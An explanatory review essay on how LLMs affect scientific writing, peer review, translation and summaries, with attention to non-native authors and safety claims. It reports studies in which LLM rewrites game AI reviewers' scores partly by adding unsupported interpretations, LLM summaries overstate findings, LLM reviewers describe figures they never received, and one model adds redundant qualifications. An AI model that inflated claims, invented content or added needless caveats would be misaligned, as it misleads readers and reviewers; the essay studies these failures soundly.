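The models also gave scores from 1 to 4 on separate criteria. Native style raised the clarity score with four of the six models and had little effect on the other scores, which is how a fair reviewer might react. All six models gave higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence when the wording was confident, although the experiments were the same.

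### Is it a penalty for hedging?

Comparison with the original papers suggests that the models mostly lowered scores for cautious wording rather than raising them for bold wording. The confident versions had more boosters as well as fewer hedges, so comparing them only with the cautious versions could not separate the two effects. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average of 4.68, the confident versions 4.58 and the cautious versions 4.17.

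The researchers then changed one kind of word at a time and tested three of the models. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three, while removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered scores. A program inserted the words using a dictionary and simple rules, so some edited sentences may have read awkwardly, and the models may have been reacting to that. The main experiment doesn't have this problem because an LLM rewrote whole sections.

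Reviewers who mark down hedges may not be making a mistake. "Our method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "our method improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably infer that the authors doubt their own results. In one example of the cautious phrasing, "we therefore evaluate" became "we therefore attempt to assess", which could make a reader wonder whether the attempt succeeded. But the tables of results were identical in both versions, so a reviewer who judged the evidence from them should have given it the same score.

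The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words and the cautious versions had 13.6, about nine times as many. Few authors would add that many, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone adds a single "may" where it belongs.

Field norms may help explain why the management reviewers liked hedges and the LLM reviewers of AI papers didn't. Bajwa and colleagues' hedged introduction had about 32 hedges per 1,000 words, more than twice the density of the cautious AI papers. They counted 21 per 1,000 in the introduction of one of their earlier management papers. The two teams didn't count hedges in exactly the same way, but a difference this large suggests that a manuscript with almost no hedges looks normal in AI research and brash in management. Both groups of reviewers may be marking down text that departs from what they usually read. Testing this would require human AI researchers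 to review the cautious and confident versions, but Macharla Vasu and colleagues used only LLMs.

### Rewriting papers for higher scores

If AI reviewers react to wording, authors can exploit that. Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments, at a cost of about 25 cents each, and AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The rewrites added both words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and hedges, such as "may" and "suggests".

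The higher score doesn't fully fit with a penalty for hedging, because the edits added hedges. Other changes may have outweighed the hedges, or the hedges may have been added where a claim had been too strong. Some edits also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so part of the higher score may reflect invented content. AI reviewers' scores therefore probably depend on more than the number of hedges.

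AI reviewers may also favor text that resembles their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they gave papers written by LLMs higher scores than comparable human papers. The researchers showed the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the LLM to 13 people trained in computer science, without saying who wrote which paper. These judges chose the human paper 56.7 percent of the time and the LLM's 33.3 percent. Because the researchers picked the most extreme pairs, the result shows that AI reviewers can disagree sharply with people, but not how often they do.

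### Hedges in safety claims

A penalty for hedging would matter particularly in safety research, where an honest claim usually needs some caution. Suppose that a researcher sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. When a test finds no failures, a standard rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tries

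With 300 tries, the model could still answer 1 percent of such requests, or 10,000 out of a million. The rule also assumes that the 300 requests resemble the ones users will send. "The model refuses harmful requests" is therefore a stronger claim than the test supports. A careful author would write that the model appears to refuse most requests of this kind but may answer up to about 1 percent of them. AI reviewers could score that sentence lower than the unqualified claim.

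The same goes for someone who objects to a safety claim. After a few hundred trials in Portuguese, the researcher in Recife could honestly write that her results suggest weaker safeguards in that language. An AI reviewer might rate her evidence lower than that of a paper declaring the safeguards robust, even if both tests were equally good. Authors who know this have a reason to delete their hedges, and readers would then no longer see where the authors themselves think the evidence is weak.

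This is an inference from ordinary conference papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't test system cards, which don't go through peer review, or whether reviewers penalize uncertainty stated as a number as much as they penalize "may". An author could try writing "0 failures in 300 tries; upper limit 1 percent", which is more informative than a hedge and harder to misread.

Second-language writers may face both problems at once. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier research on students which found that first- and second-language writers differ in how widely and precisely they express doubt and certainty. A writer who knows few ways to qualify a claim may leave out a hedge that the evidence requires, or use a vague "may" where a native speaker would choose something more exact.

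It isn't clear which way this would tilt the scores. In an earlier count of almost 2,000 management and psychology papers, Bajwa and others found that American authors used more hedges than European and Indian ones. If that were also true in AI research, authors outside the United States might do slightly better with AI reviewers. They would also be more likely to overstate their findings, and an AI reviewer with this bias would not discourage them.

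### Why the editorial records look different

The AI reviewers' indifference to native style seems to conflict with records from real journals and conferences. Before ChatGPT, ICLR reviewers gave slightly lower ratings to papers from countries where English is not the main language. Research summarized by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates, even after adjustment for other differences.

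One likely reason is that the "non-native" rewrites contain no errors. The ICLR reviewers whom Lepp and Smith interviewed recognized non-native authors by missing plurals and wrong tenses, and the experiment removed those clues. The abstracts that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues used did contain such errors, and human readers rated them lower, though the evidence is weak.

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compared 11,000 LLM-written reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the human reviews of the same papers. The LLMs' ratings were higher and varied less, and their reviews often missed specific weaknesses that people had pointed out. Models that miss weaknesses in the science could easily miss problems with the English too.

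If human reviewers react to errors rather than to narrow vocabulary, software that corrects grammar should remove much of the penalty. That would fit the smaller penalties at ICLR after ChatGPT became available.

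## AI-assisted writing in the publication record

Scientists took up LLMs for writing within about three years, and many don't disclose it. Researchers therefore use vocabulary to estimate how many papers were written with an LLM's help. LLMs use certain words more often than people do. When those words suddenly spread through thousands of papers, the size of the increase indicates how many authors used an LLM.

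### Estimating AI use from word counts

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this method to almost 1.2 million open-access papers. One of their marker words is "these". They fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts containing the word from 2018 to 2022, which predicted a share of 33 percent for December 2025. The actual share was 50 percent. Each abstract counts once, however often it uses the word, so the excess implies that LLMs helped write at least 17 percent of abstracts.

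The real share must be higher, because some of the LLM-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway:

observed share = (1 − AI share) × human rate + AI share × AI rate

Nobody knows how often LLM-edited abstracts contain "these", but the AI rate can't exceed 100 percent. Setting it at 100 percent gives a tighter minimum:

AI share ≥ (observed share − human rate) ÷ (1 − human rate) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25 percent

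Holzwarth and colleagues then counted papers with at least one word from a large set of markers. If nearly every LLM-edited paper contains one, this method estimates the share of LLM-edited papers rather than only a minimum. In simulations, it came within 2 percentage points of the true share. For December 2025, it estimated LLM use in 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers. A paper with one LLM-polished paragraph counts the same as a paper that an LLM wrote from start to finish.

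Authors outside the mainly English-speaking countries use LLMs more. In 2025, LLM use was estimated at 72 percent for their papers and 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries, with South Korea at 85 percent and Britain at 28. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists ...*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the share of AI-generated sentences and found a smaller difference. From 2021 to 2024, that share rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in papers from English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures must be almost entirely false positives, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, the increase was larger for junior and less-cited scientists.

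Word counts can't identify which papers had help, or whether the LLM translated a draft, fixed its grammar or invented its argument. Estimates based on them also depend on a guess about how people would have written without LLMs. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the method to Korean, notes that the excess in word use is strictly a minimum for how many abstracts depart from the old trend in wording. That number can differ from how many were written with LLM help, because some scientists may have picked up LLM vocabulary from reading it, while others avoid words that have become notorious. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) adds that native English speakers may be better at removing odd phrases from a model's draft. If so, their LLM use is harder to detect, and the true difference between native and non-native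 speakers is smaller than the estimates suggest.

Another common method is to have an LLM rewrite old abstracts, record which words become more common, and look for those words in new papers. The results depend on the model and the instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated LLM use at 35 percent and the other at 18 percent.

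The vocabulary of AI-assisted writing also changes with new models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of LLMs rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6 percent of those by GPT-5 and OpenAI's later models. Detectors trained on all of a company's earlier versions caught far more of the rewrites by most new ones, but the largest failures coincided with the largest shifts in vocabulary. A survey of the literature that relied on words typical of GPT-4 could therefore show AI use falling when authors had only switched models.

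### More papers per author, and a dispute over how many

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether authors publish more once they start using LLMs. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and dated each author's adoption to the first abstract their detector flagged. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstract, adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The team excluded the core fields of AI because output there was already growing rapidly, so these figures don't directly describe AI researchers.

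The gains were largest for authors who probably learned English as a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred language background from names and institutions. The increase ranged from 43.0 percent on arXiv to 89.3 percent on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. bioRxiv was the only repository where authors with Asian names gained significantly less in English-speaking countries than in Asia. The lack of a significant difference elsewhere is a little surprising if the benefit comes from help with English, because people who work in English every day should need less help.

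The team warned against attributing the increase to LLMs. Scientists choose whether to adopt them, and an ambitious scientist might start using one when she also starts writing more papers. The detector can't identify which co-author used the LLM, and it misses authors who edit the output heavily.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more basic problem. Suppose that an author submits two papers a month on average and never changes, and that a useless detector flags 20 percent of papers at random. The month before her first flag contains, by definition, no flagged paper, so it is more likely to be a month in which she submitted little. If her monthly totals vary as chance events usually do, that month averages 1.6 papers. Later months average 2 again, and her output seems to have grown by 25 percent:

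spurious gain = 1 ÷ (1 − flag rate) − 1

They also tried useless detectors on real arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original analysis showed an average gain of about 43 percent. Flagging papers whose abstracts contained "data", "paper" or "find" instead gave a gain of about 45 percent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 percent. The LLM detector gave a gain of about 12 percent for a period before ChatGPT existed.

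In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the distortion is real but argue that it doesn't explain the whole increase in output. Compared with random flags at the same rate, their detector's flags still showed about 13 percent more output. For authors with papers flagged in 2023, output was 17 to 25 percent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same comparison before ChatGPT showed no increase. This method avoids the timing problem but has no control group, so it would include any general growth in submissions. Their most cautious comparison leaves a gain of about 7 percent, which they regard as a minimum. A modest increase therefore seems likely, but the original percentages are probably much too high.

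The reply doesn't recalculate the gains by language background, but the distortion could affect that comparison too. It grows with the flag rate, and detectors flag more papers by authors from non-English-speaking countries. If the flag rate were 10 percent for one group and 20 percent for another, the formula would give gains of 11 and 25 percent even if LLMs had helped nobody. The distortion may explain part of the apparent advantage for Asian authors.

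Liu and colleagues provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on estimating when authors adopted AI. Biomedical authors whose use of AI text grew most also tended to publish slightly more, and this association was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. The gap in output between English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries was narrower among heavier users, but it may not have closed. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* cites a study in which publications grew but the gap between native and non-native speakers remained.

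### Sounding American and being heard

LLMs also shift non-native writers' text toward American norms, because their training data lean toward American English (*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, 2026). In *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025), Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues measured this in 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar wording and content got similar numbers. They then compared each article with those by all-American teams in the same field and year. The average similarity was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

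They counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a marker word that had at least quadrupled in frequency in its field since 2021. Relative to other articles from the same countries, AI-assisted articles moved closer to the American style by 0.15 percent in 2023 and 0.4 percent in 2024. The 2024 shift is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. American authors use LLMs too, so both groups might have been converging on the style of LLMs, but the result held when the team excluded American papers with marker words.

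The shift was strongest in teams that had the least help with English. These were teams from a single country, especially one whose language is distant from English, and international teams with no member in an English-speaking country. The shift was also stronger in low-impact journals, which other scientists cite less, so many of the researchers who now sound more American may still have few readers.

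Christian Rutzer, one of the researchers, expects the change to help. He told Science|Business that some papers by native speakers used to compete because their language was better, not their content. If so, better English from non-native speakers would remove an unfair advantage. But his team did not measure acceptance rates, citations or replies.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined acceptance at the management journal *Organization Science*, using a commercial detector, Pangram, to score 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 for AI-written text. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely than other teams to have a paper rejected without review, after adjustment for readability and AI use. A fully AI-written abstract was associated with a further increase of about 19 points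 in both groups, so AI-written text did not narrow the gap. Among papers that editors sent out for review, AI text was associated with more rejections only for teams with at least one member based in a main English-speaking country.

When the team compared submissions by the same author, AI use made no significant difference. Authors with weaker work may therefore rely on LLMs more, rather than AI text making good papers worse. The journal also attracts people under pressure to publish in a short list of prestigious journals. At ICLR, by contrast, the small penalties for authors in non-English-speaking countries shrank after ChatGPT's release. Better English may matter more when reviewers can't see where a paper comes from, or when it fixes outright mistakes, but it can't make a topic interesting to an editor.

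### Fewer co-authors from English-speaking countries

Before LLMs, a scientist who struggled with English could ask a colleague abroad to coauthor the paper. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, looked for changes in habits like this in all 109,393 research articles that the journal *PLOS ONE* published from 2019 to 2025. They classified each article by where its first author worked and counted authors in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as native English speakers, whatever their first language.

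In 2019, articles by native first authors were on average 728 words longer than those by non-native first authors. By 2025 the difference was 443 words, or 39 percent less. Articles by both groups grew longer after 2022, by 8.9 percent for non-native authors and 5.3 percent for native authors. The extra words could be fuller descriptions of methods, which would help anyone checking the work, or padding, which would slow them down.

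Teams with a non-native-speaking first author shrank from an average of 6.54 people in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while teams with a native-speaking first author stayed at 6.61. The share of non-native speakers' first-author papers with at least one native-speaking co-author fell from 17.8 percent in 2019 to 12.2 percent in 2025, a drop of 31 percent. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a 36 percent drop in the likelihood of such collaboration, but that figure is the drop in the odds.

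About a quarter of the decline came before ChatGPT, since the odds for 2022 imply a share of about 16.5 percent. The pandemic, political tension between the United States and China, and a change in who publishes in *PLOS ONE* could each account for some of the rest. Papers from Asia rose from 51 to 65 percent of the non-native group between 2022 and 2025. None of these explains the whole decline, because the share fell on every continent. The researchers suggest that LLMs now do some of the language work that co-authors used to do, but they have no data on who used them.

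How much scrutiny is lost with these co-authors depends on what they did. Someone who only corrected the grammar probably provided little. But a colleague who reads closely enough to rewrite a paragraph often has to ask what it means, and may find that the data don't support it. She can see the raw results, which a reviewer usually can't, and her own reputation is at risk if the paper is wrong. If the researcher in Recife tested a model's refusals in Portuguese with a colleague in Toronto, the colleague might ask whether the same requests had failed in English. An LLM told to improve the prose may polish it without pointing out the missing comparison. A co-author abroad can also mention the finding to people who would never come across the paper.

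Contribution statements, in which authors list who did what, offer some indirect evidence of how much co-authors check each other's work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, analyzed 137,120 papers with these statements, mostly from the publisher of *PLOS ONE*. Co-authors' task lists grew more alike until 2022, when their average similarity was 0.379, but by 2025 it had fallen to 0.357. People who share a task can catch each other's mistakes, so less overlap could mean less checking within teams. The drop is small, though, and the share of papers that credit someone with validating the results rose slightly, from 54.1 percent in 2020–2022 to 55.2 percent in 2023–2025. In a larger sample of mostly biomedical scientists, the share of papers with co-authors from different fields also rose, which suggests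 that scientists in general are not retreating from collaboration.

### What fluent prose tells a reviewer

Reviewers have long used good writing as a sign of a paper's merit. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it is still a reliable sign. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

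Gartenberg and colleagues use the same Flesch score to measure quality, but they treat harder prose as worse. They report that the writing in submissions to their journal got worse by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026, mostly because of AI text. Both teams observe that LLMs produce longer words and sentences, but they disagree about whether to call this sophistication or clutter. Under either interpretation, complex prose no longer indicates a careful author.

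AI tools can help people write better while making good writing a less reliable sign of sound research. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of 1,000 papers are sound. Before AI tools, 80 percent of the sound papers and 40 percent of the weak ones read well. With AI tools, those figures rise to 95 and 90 percent.

| | Before AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers that read well | 400 | 475 |
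| Weak papers that read well | 200 | 450 |
| Chance that a fluent paper is sound | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sound papers that read badly | 100 | 25 |
| Weak papers that read badly | 300 | 50 |
| Chance that a clumsy paper is sound | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The number of sound papers held back by their English falls from 100 to 25, which is a real gain for the researchers who wrote the other 75. But a fluent paper is now barely more likely than not to be sound. An editor who sends every fluent paper to review must find reviewers for 925 papers instead of 600, and only 75 of the additional 325 are sound.

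Kusumegi and colleagues warn that under that pressure, editors and reviewers may rely more on who wrote a paper and where. Suppose that 40 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the weak ones come from famous universities, and that papers of equal quality are equally likely to be fluent wherever they come from. The probability that a fluent paper is sound is then 0.68 if it comes from a famous university, about what it used to be for any fluent paper, and 0.44 if it comes from elsewhere. An editor can regain the old level of confidence by reading only papers from famous universities, but she would then miss 300 of the 500 sound papers, compared with the 100 she missed when she judged by prose.

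This is also worse for outsiders because a researcher in Recife could improve her English or pay an editor, but she can't give herself a degree from a famous university.

Nobody has yet shown that reviewers have made this switch. Double-blind review should limit any such change at conferences, although some reviewers guess where an author is from when the writing resembles ChatGPT's. Preprints and system cards, however, show names and employers to every reader.

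Editors can still recognize weak work by reading it. *Organization Science* rejected without review 70 percent of the submissions with the most AI text, compared with 44 percent of those with little or none. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors judged the content and mostly didn't realize an LLM had written the text. But reading that closely takes time, and submissions had risen by 42 percent.

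Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that LLMs might also help with the checking. So far, LLMs are a poor substitute for a careful reader. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), LLM reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

### Reading, letters and reviews

A few researchers have measured activities closer to scrutiny than writing papers. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to study how people find papers. After Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine Bing in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened books 26 percent more often, relative to visitors from Google, and chose slightly newer and less-cited work. This suggests that AI search can lead readers beyond the famous papers, which would help anyone looking for an obscure failed replication. But people who open a paper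 may not read or check it.

Letters to the editor are a more direct measure, because scientists use them to criticize published papers. In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues found abnormal growth in published letters from 2023 to 2025 and attributed it to generative AI. Much of the growth came from a small group of authors who had been among the least prolific 5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and then moved into the top 5 percent, largely by displacing other authors. According to *The Editor Got a Letter From 'Dr. B.S.'* in The New York Times, these authors are probably using chatbots to lengthen their publication lists.

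So critiques have become more numerous, though not many more people are writing them. Journals have limited space for letters, and editors have limited time to read them. A non-native speaker who uses an LLM to put a real objection into English now competes with people who send dozens of letters, and hers may look like theirs.

Peer reviews are changing as well. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) compares reviews from leading AI conferences before and after LLMs and finds the largest changes at ICLR, where reviews now have longer words and sentences. At *Organization Science*, more than 30 percent of recent reviews contain some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits. The more AI text a review contained, the more it dealt with theory and the less with data. This is a concern for anyone worried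 about false claims, because faulty data can invalidate a paper even when its theory is sensible.

AI-written reviews had no measurable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the human reviewers. To handle the workload, the journal has gone from six to eleven deputy editors and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors, all volunteers.

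## Tests of machine translation and AI summaries as ways to read research

Better English helps researchers publish their own work and read the work they want to check. Translation software and LLM summaries could save slower readers many hours if they don't change what the text claims. Economists have studied what people do when technical writing in a foreign language suddenly becomes readable. Computer scientists and philosophers have tested how well translations and summaries preserve a paper's meaning.

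### What happened when patents became readable

The best causal evidence comes from patents, because a new law or a website upgrade can make thousands of them readable on a single day. Higham and Nagaoka (2022), in *Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion*, used a change in American law. When a Japanese company applied for a patent in both Japan and the United States, the Japanese patent office published the application 18 months after the first filing. The American office kept its English version secret until it granted the patent. From November 29, 2000, it also published applications after 18 months. The Japanese text still came out at the same time, so the main change for inventors in the United States was that they got an English text with it.

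The study covers 1,385 inventions that Japanese firms had filed only in these two countries, from roughly six months on either side of the change. For each one, Higham and Nagaoka measured how long it took for a US-based inventor, and for a Japan-based inventor, to first cite it in a patent.

Early publication in English cut the American delay by 12.9 percent relative to the Japanese delay. This closed almost half of the gap between them, or 0.129 of 0.277 on the study's logarithmic scale.

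To test whether Americans simply prefer to cite documents from their own patent office, Higham and Nagaoka repeated the analysis for inventions that the firms had also filed in Europe, where the patent office had already been publishing English versions after 18 months. For these, the relative change was only 0.6 percent and not significant. This comparison is more persuasive than the study's significance tests, which group the data by country and are unreliable with only two countries.

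Almost all the gain went to small firms and firms with little investment in the Japanese market, and it was confined to high-quality patents. Nobody could tell which patents mattered before reading them. A large company could pay translators and expect to profit from what it learned, but a small one couldn't afford to translate a hundred patents to find the one it needed. A volunteer who doubts a safety claim is in much the same position as the small firm.

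Those English texts were patent applications written for the American patent office. The closest evidence on machine translation comes from *Patents and knowledge diffusion* (Buettner, Firat and Raiteri, 2022). In September 2013, Google added Chinese patent applications, with English translations, to its searchable patent database. US inventors then cited Chinese patents more, relative to a control group of patents that Google translated only in 2016. According to Higham and Nagaoka's account of the study, the control patents were Korean, and the effect was strongest for small firms, for patents with figures, and for teams of inventors with no Asian names. The last result fits a language effect, since those teams were probably the least likely to include someone who read Chinese.

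Higham and Nagaoka object that the study compares the five years before the upgrade with the five years after, and Chinese inventions were also improving over that period. Google made the patents searchable and readable at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of finding them more easily from the effect of being able to read them.

*Breaking the Language Barriers?*, a finance paper, offers some evidence that translation also improves judgment. It uses the fact that Google Translate added languages at different times. As the service added languages, American analysts' forecasts for some multinational firms became more accurate. Forecast accuracy is a better measure of understanding than citations, because people can check a forecast against what happens.

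Like papers, patents are technical, formulaic and full of references to earlier work. But a company has money at stake in reading a rival's patent, and American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about. Few readers of a safety report have such strong reasons to read it. The patent studies also cover Americans who couldn't read Japanese or Chinese. A Brazilian computer scientist usually knows some English, so translation may help her less. And an inventor who cites a patent is rarely disputing it. The studies are therefore good evidence that translation helps people find and use technical work, but they don't show that it leads more people to dispute that work.

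A correlation among scientific papers points the same way. Current Conservation's *Lost in Translation* reports that non-English articles with an English abstract received significantly more citations than those without one. But authors who add an English abstract may also choose topics of wider interest.

### LLM translations of whole papers

In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) used the LLM GPT-4o to translate scientific articles into 28 languages. To measure accuracy, they had the model write 50 multiple-choice questions about each of six English articles, on subjects from archaeology to quantum optics. In a separate session, the model answered the questions using only the translated article, and the translation's score was the percentage it got right. The researchers used only articles on which the model had scored zero without the text, so it couldn't answer from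 memory.

Scores averaged 95.9 percent and ranged from 91.7 percent for Tamil to 98.0 percent for Swedish. The model scored 97.3 percent on the original English articles, so a reader of the Tamil version would get about three more questions wrong out of 50 than a reader of the original.

Much of that small gap may have come from translating the quiz questions rather than the papers. When Kleidermacher and Zou left the questions in English, the average score rose to 97.2 percent, almost the same as for the original articles.

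The test is lenient in other respects. GPT-4o translated the papers, wrote the questions and answered them, so it could misread a term the same way each time without losing a point. Google Translate scored 95.8 percent, which suggests that the quiz is too easy to distinguish between translators. The questions also focus on results, such as the percentage of patients who reported a symptom, and numbers are easy to translate. A translation could change every "may" to "does" and still get full marks on such questions.

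Kleidermacher and Zou also asked 15 researchers to judge translations of their own papers into their native languages. Fourteen found few or no problems in how the translation conveyed the original information, and 13 thought that other speakers of the language would understand the key ideas. They were less happy with the style and the technical terms. The French version used a literal phrase for "edge coupling" instead of the usual one. The Spanish version translated "gap", as in an energy gap, as *brecha*, although many Spanish-speaking physicists say "gap". Five researchers complained that the model had translated terms they would have left in English.

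Two participants noticed that a term changed from one part of the paper to another, probably because the model processed each article a few paragraphs at a time. This is a nuisance for most readers, but a critic might think the two names referred to different tests. Authors know what each sentence in their own work is supposed to mean, so they may not notice an ambiguity that would mislead another reader.

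The evidence is thinnest for languages with little training data. Urdu, Telugu and Tamil scored slightly below the others, but each has tens of millions of speakers and a large written literature, so their results may not hold for smaller languages. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) includes summaries of European Union legal documents in 24 languages. Their factual accuracy varied by language, broadly in line with how much data exists for each. But summarizing legal documents in European languages is a different task from translating a paper into Tamil. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and current models probably translate better. Testing whether they preserve an author's caution would require a quiz with questions about it.

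### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Few people will read a 200-page report in any language if a one-page summary is available. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals in science and medicine. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

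- dropping the limits on who or what a result applies to, so that "the treated patients improved" becomes "the treatment is effective"
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a report on one sample reads like a standing fact
- turning a finding into a recommendation

One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period and added the word "safe".

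Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table gives the number of summaries that did, first after a plain request and then after one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

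Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, except with Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with the plain request, the count doubled from 20 to 40, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = .064).

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLM summaries of the 100 full articles, all medical, with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for an LLM summary as for a specialist's. Press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse than the specialists.

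Some of the changes they counted are harmless. "Was associated with" and "is associated with" often mean the same to a reader. Tense is also a poor guide across languages. Chinese verbs don't have tenses, so a Chinese summary has to mark the limits of a result in another way, such as with "in this study".

### Newer models make errors in both directions

Several studies from 2026 test newer models on related tasks, though none repeats Peters and Chin-Yee's method exactly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs, most of them small, by having them paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. A sixth model then judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The certainty changed in 37.5 percent of GPT-5.4 nano's paraphrases and 64 percent of Llama 3.3's. When asked to rewrite the findings as newspaper reports, two of the models changed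 the certainty in about three-quarters of cases. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

Some of these changes must be slight, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another. The judging model matched their average verdict more closely than a typical individual did. Small changes can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty in 20 percent of them after one round and in 40 percent after five. A safety claim can go through several rounds of rewording as it passes from a system card to a news story, a summary and a translation.

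Larger models still trail human summarizers in accuracy. Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries by humans, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models without telling them which were which. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But GPT's and Claude's summaries read more smoothly, so readers get less warning of an error than ALPAC's readers did. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with the summaries averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 is fully faithful and 1 is a clear violation.

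The newest GPT models can instead make claims too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 LLMs to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 8 percent. Two doctoral students compared a selection of its changes with the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, had nearly as strong an effect. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added unsupported qualifications.

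Telling a model to be accurate led to stronger claims in most of the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee studied and weaker claims in GPT-6 Astra's revisions. The tasks differ, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra also weakens claims when it summarizes or translates. But readers can't assume that this instruction will preserve a claim's original strength.

Adjusting technical settings is no more dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they minimized the randomness in the model's word choice, and they recommend this setting for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that nearly the same setting increased changes in certainty.

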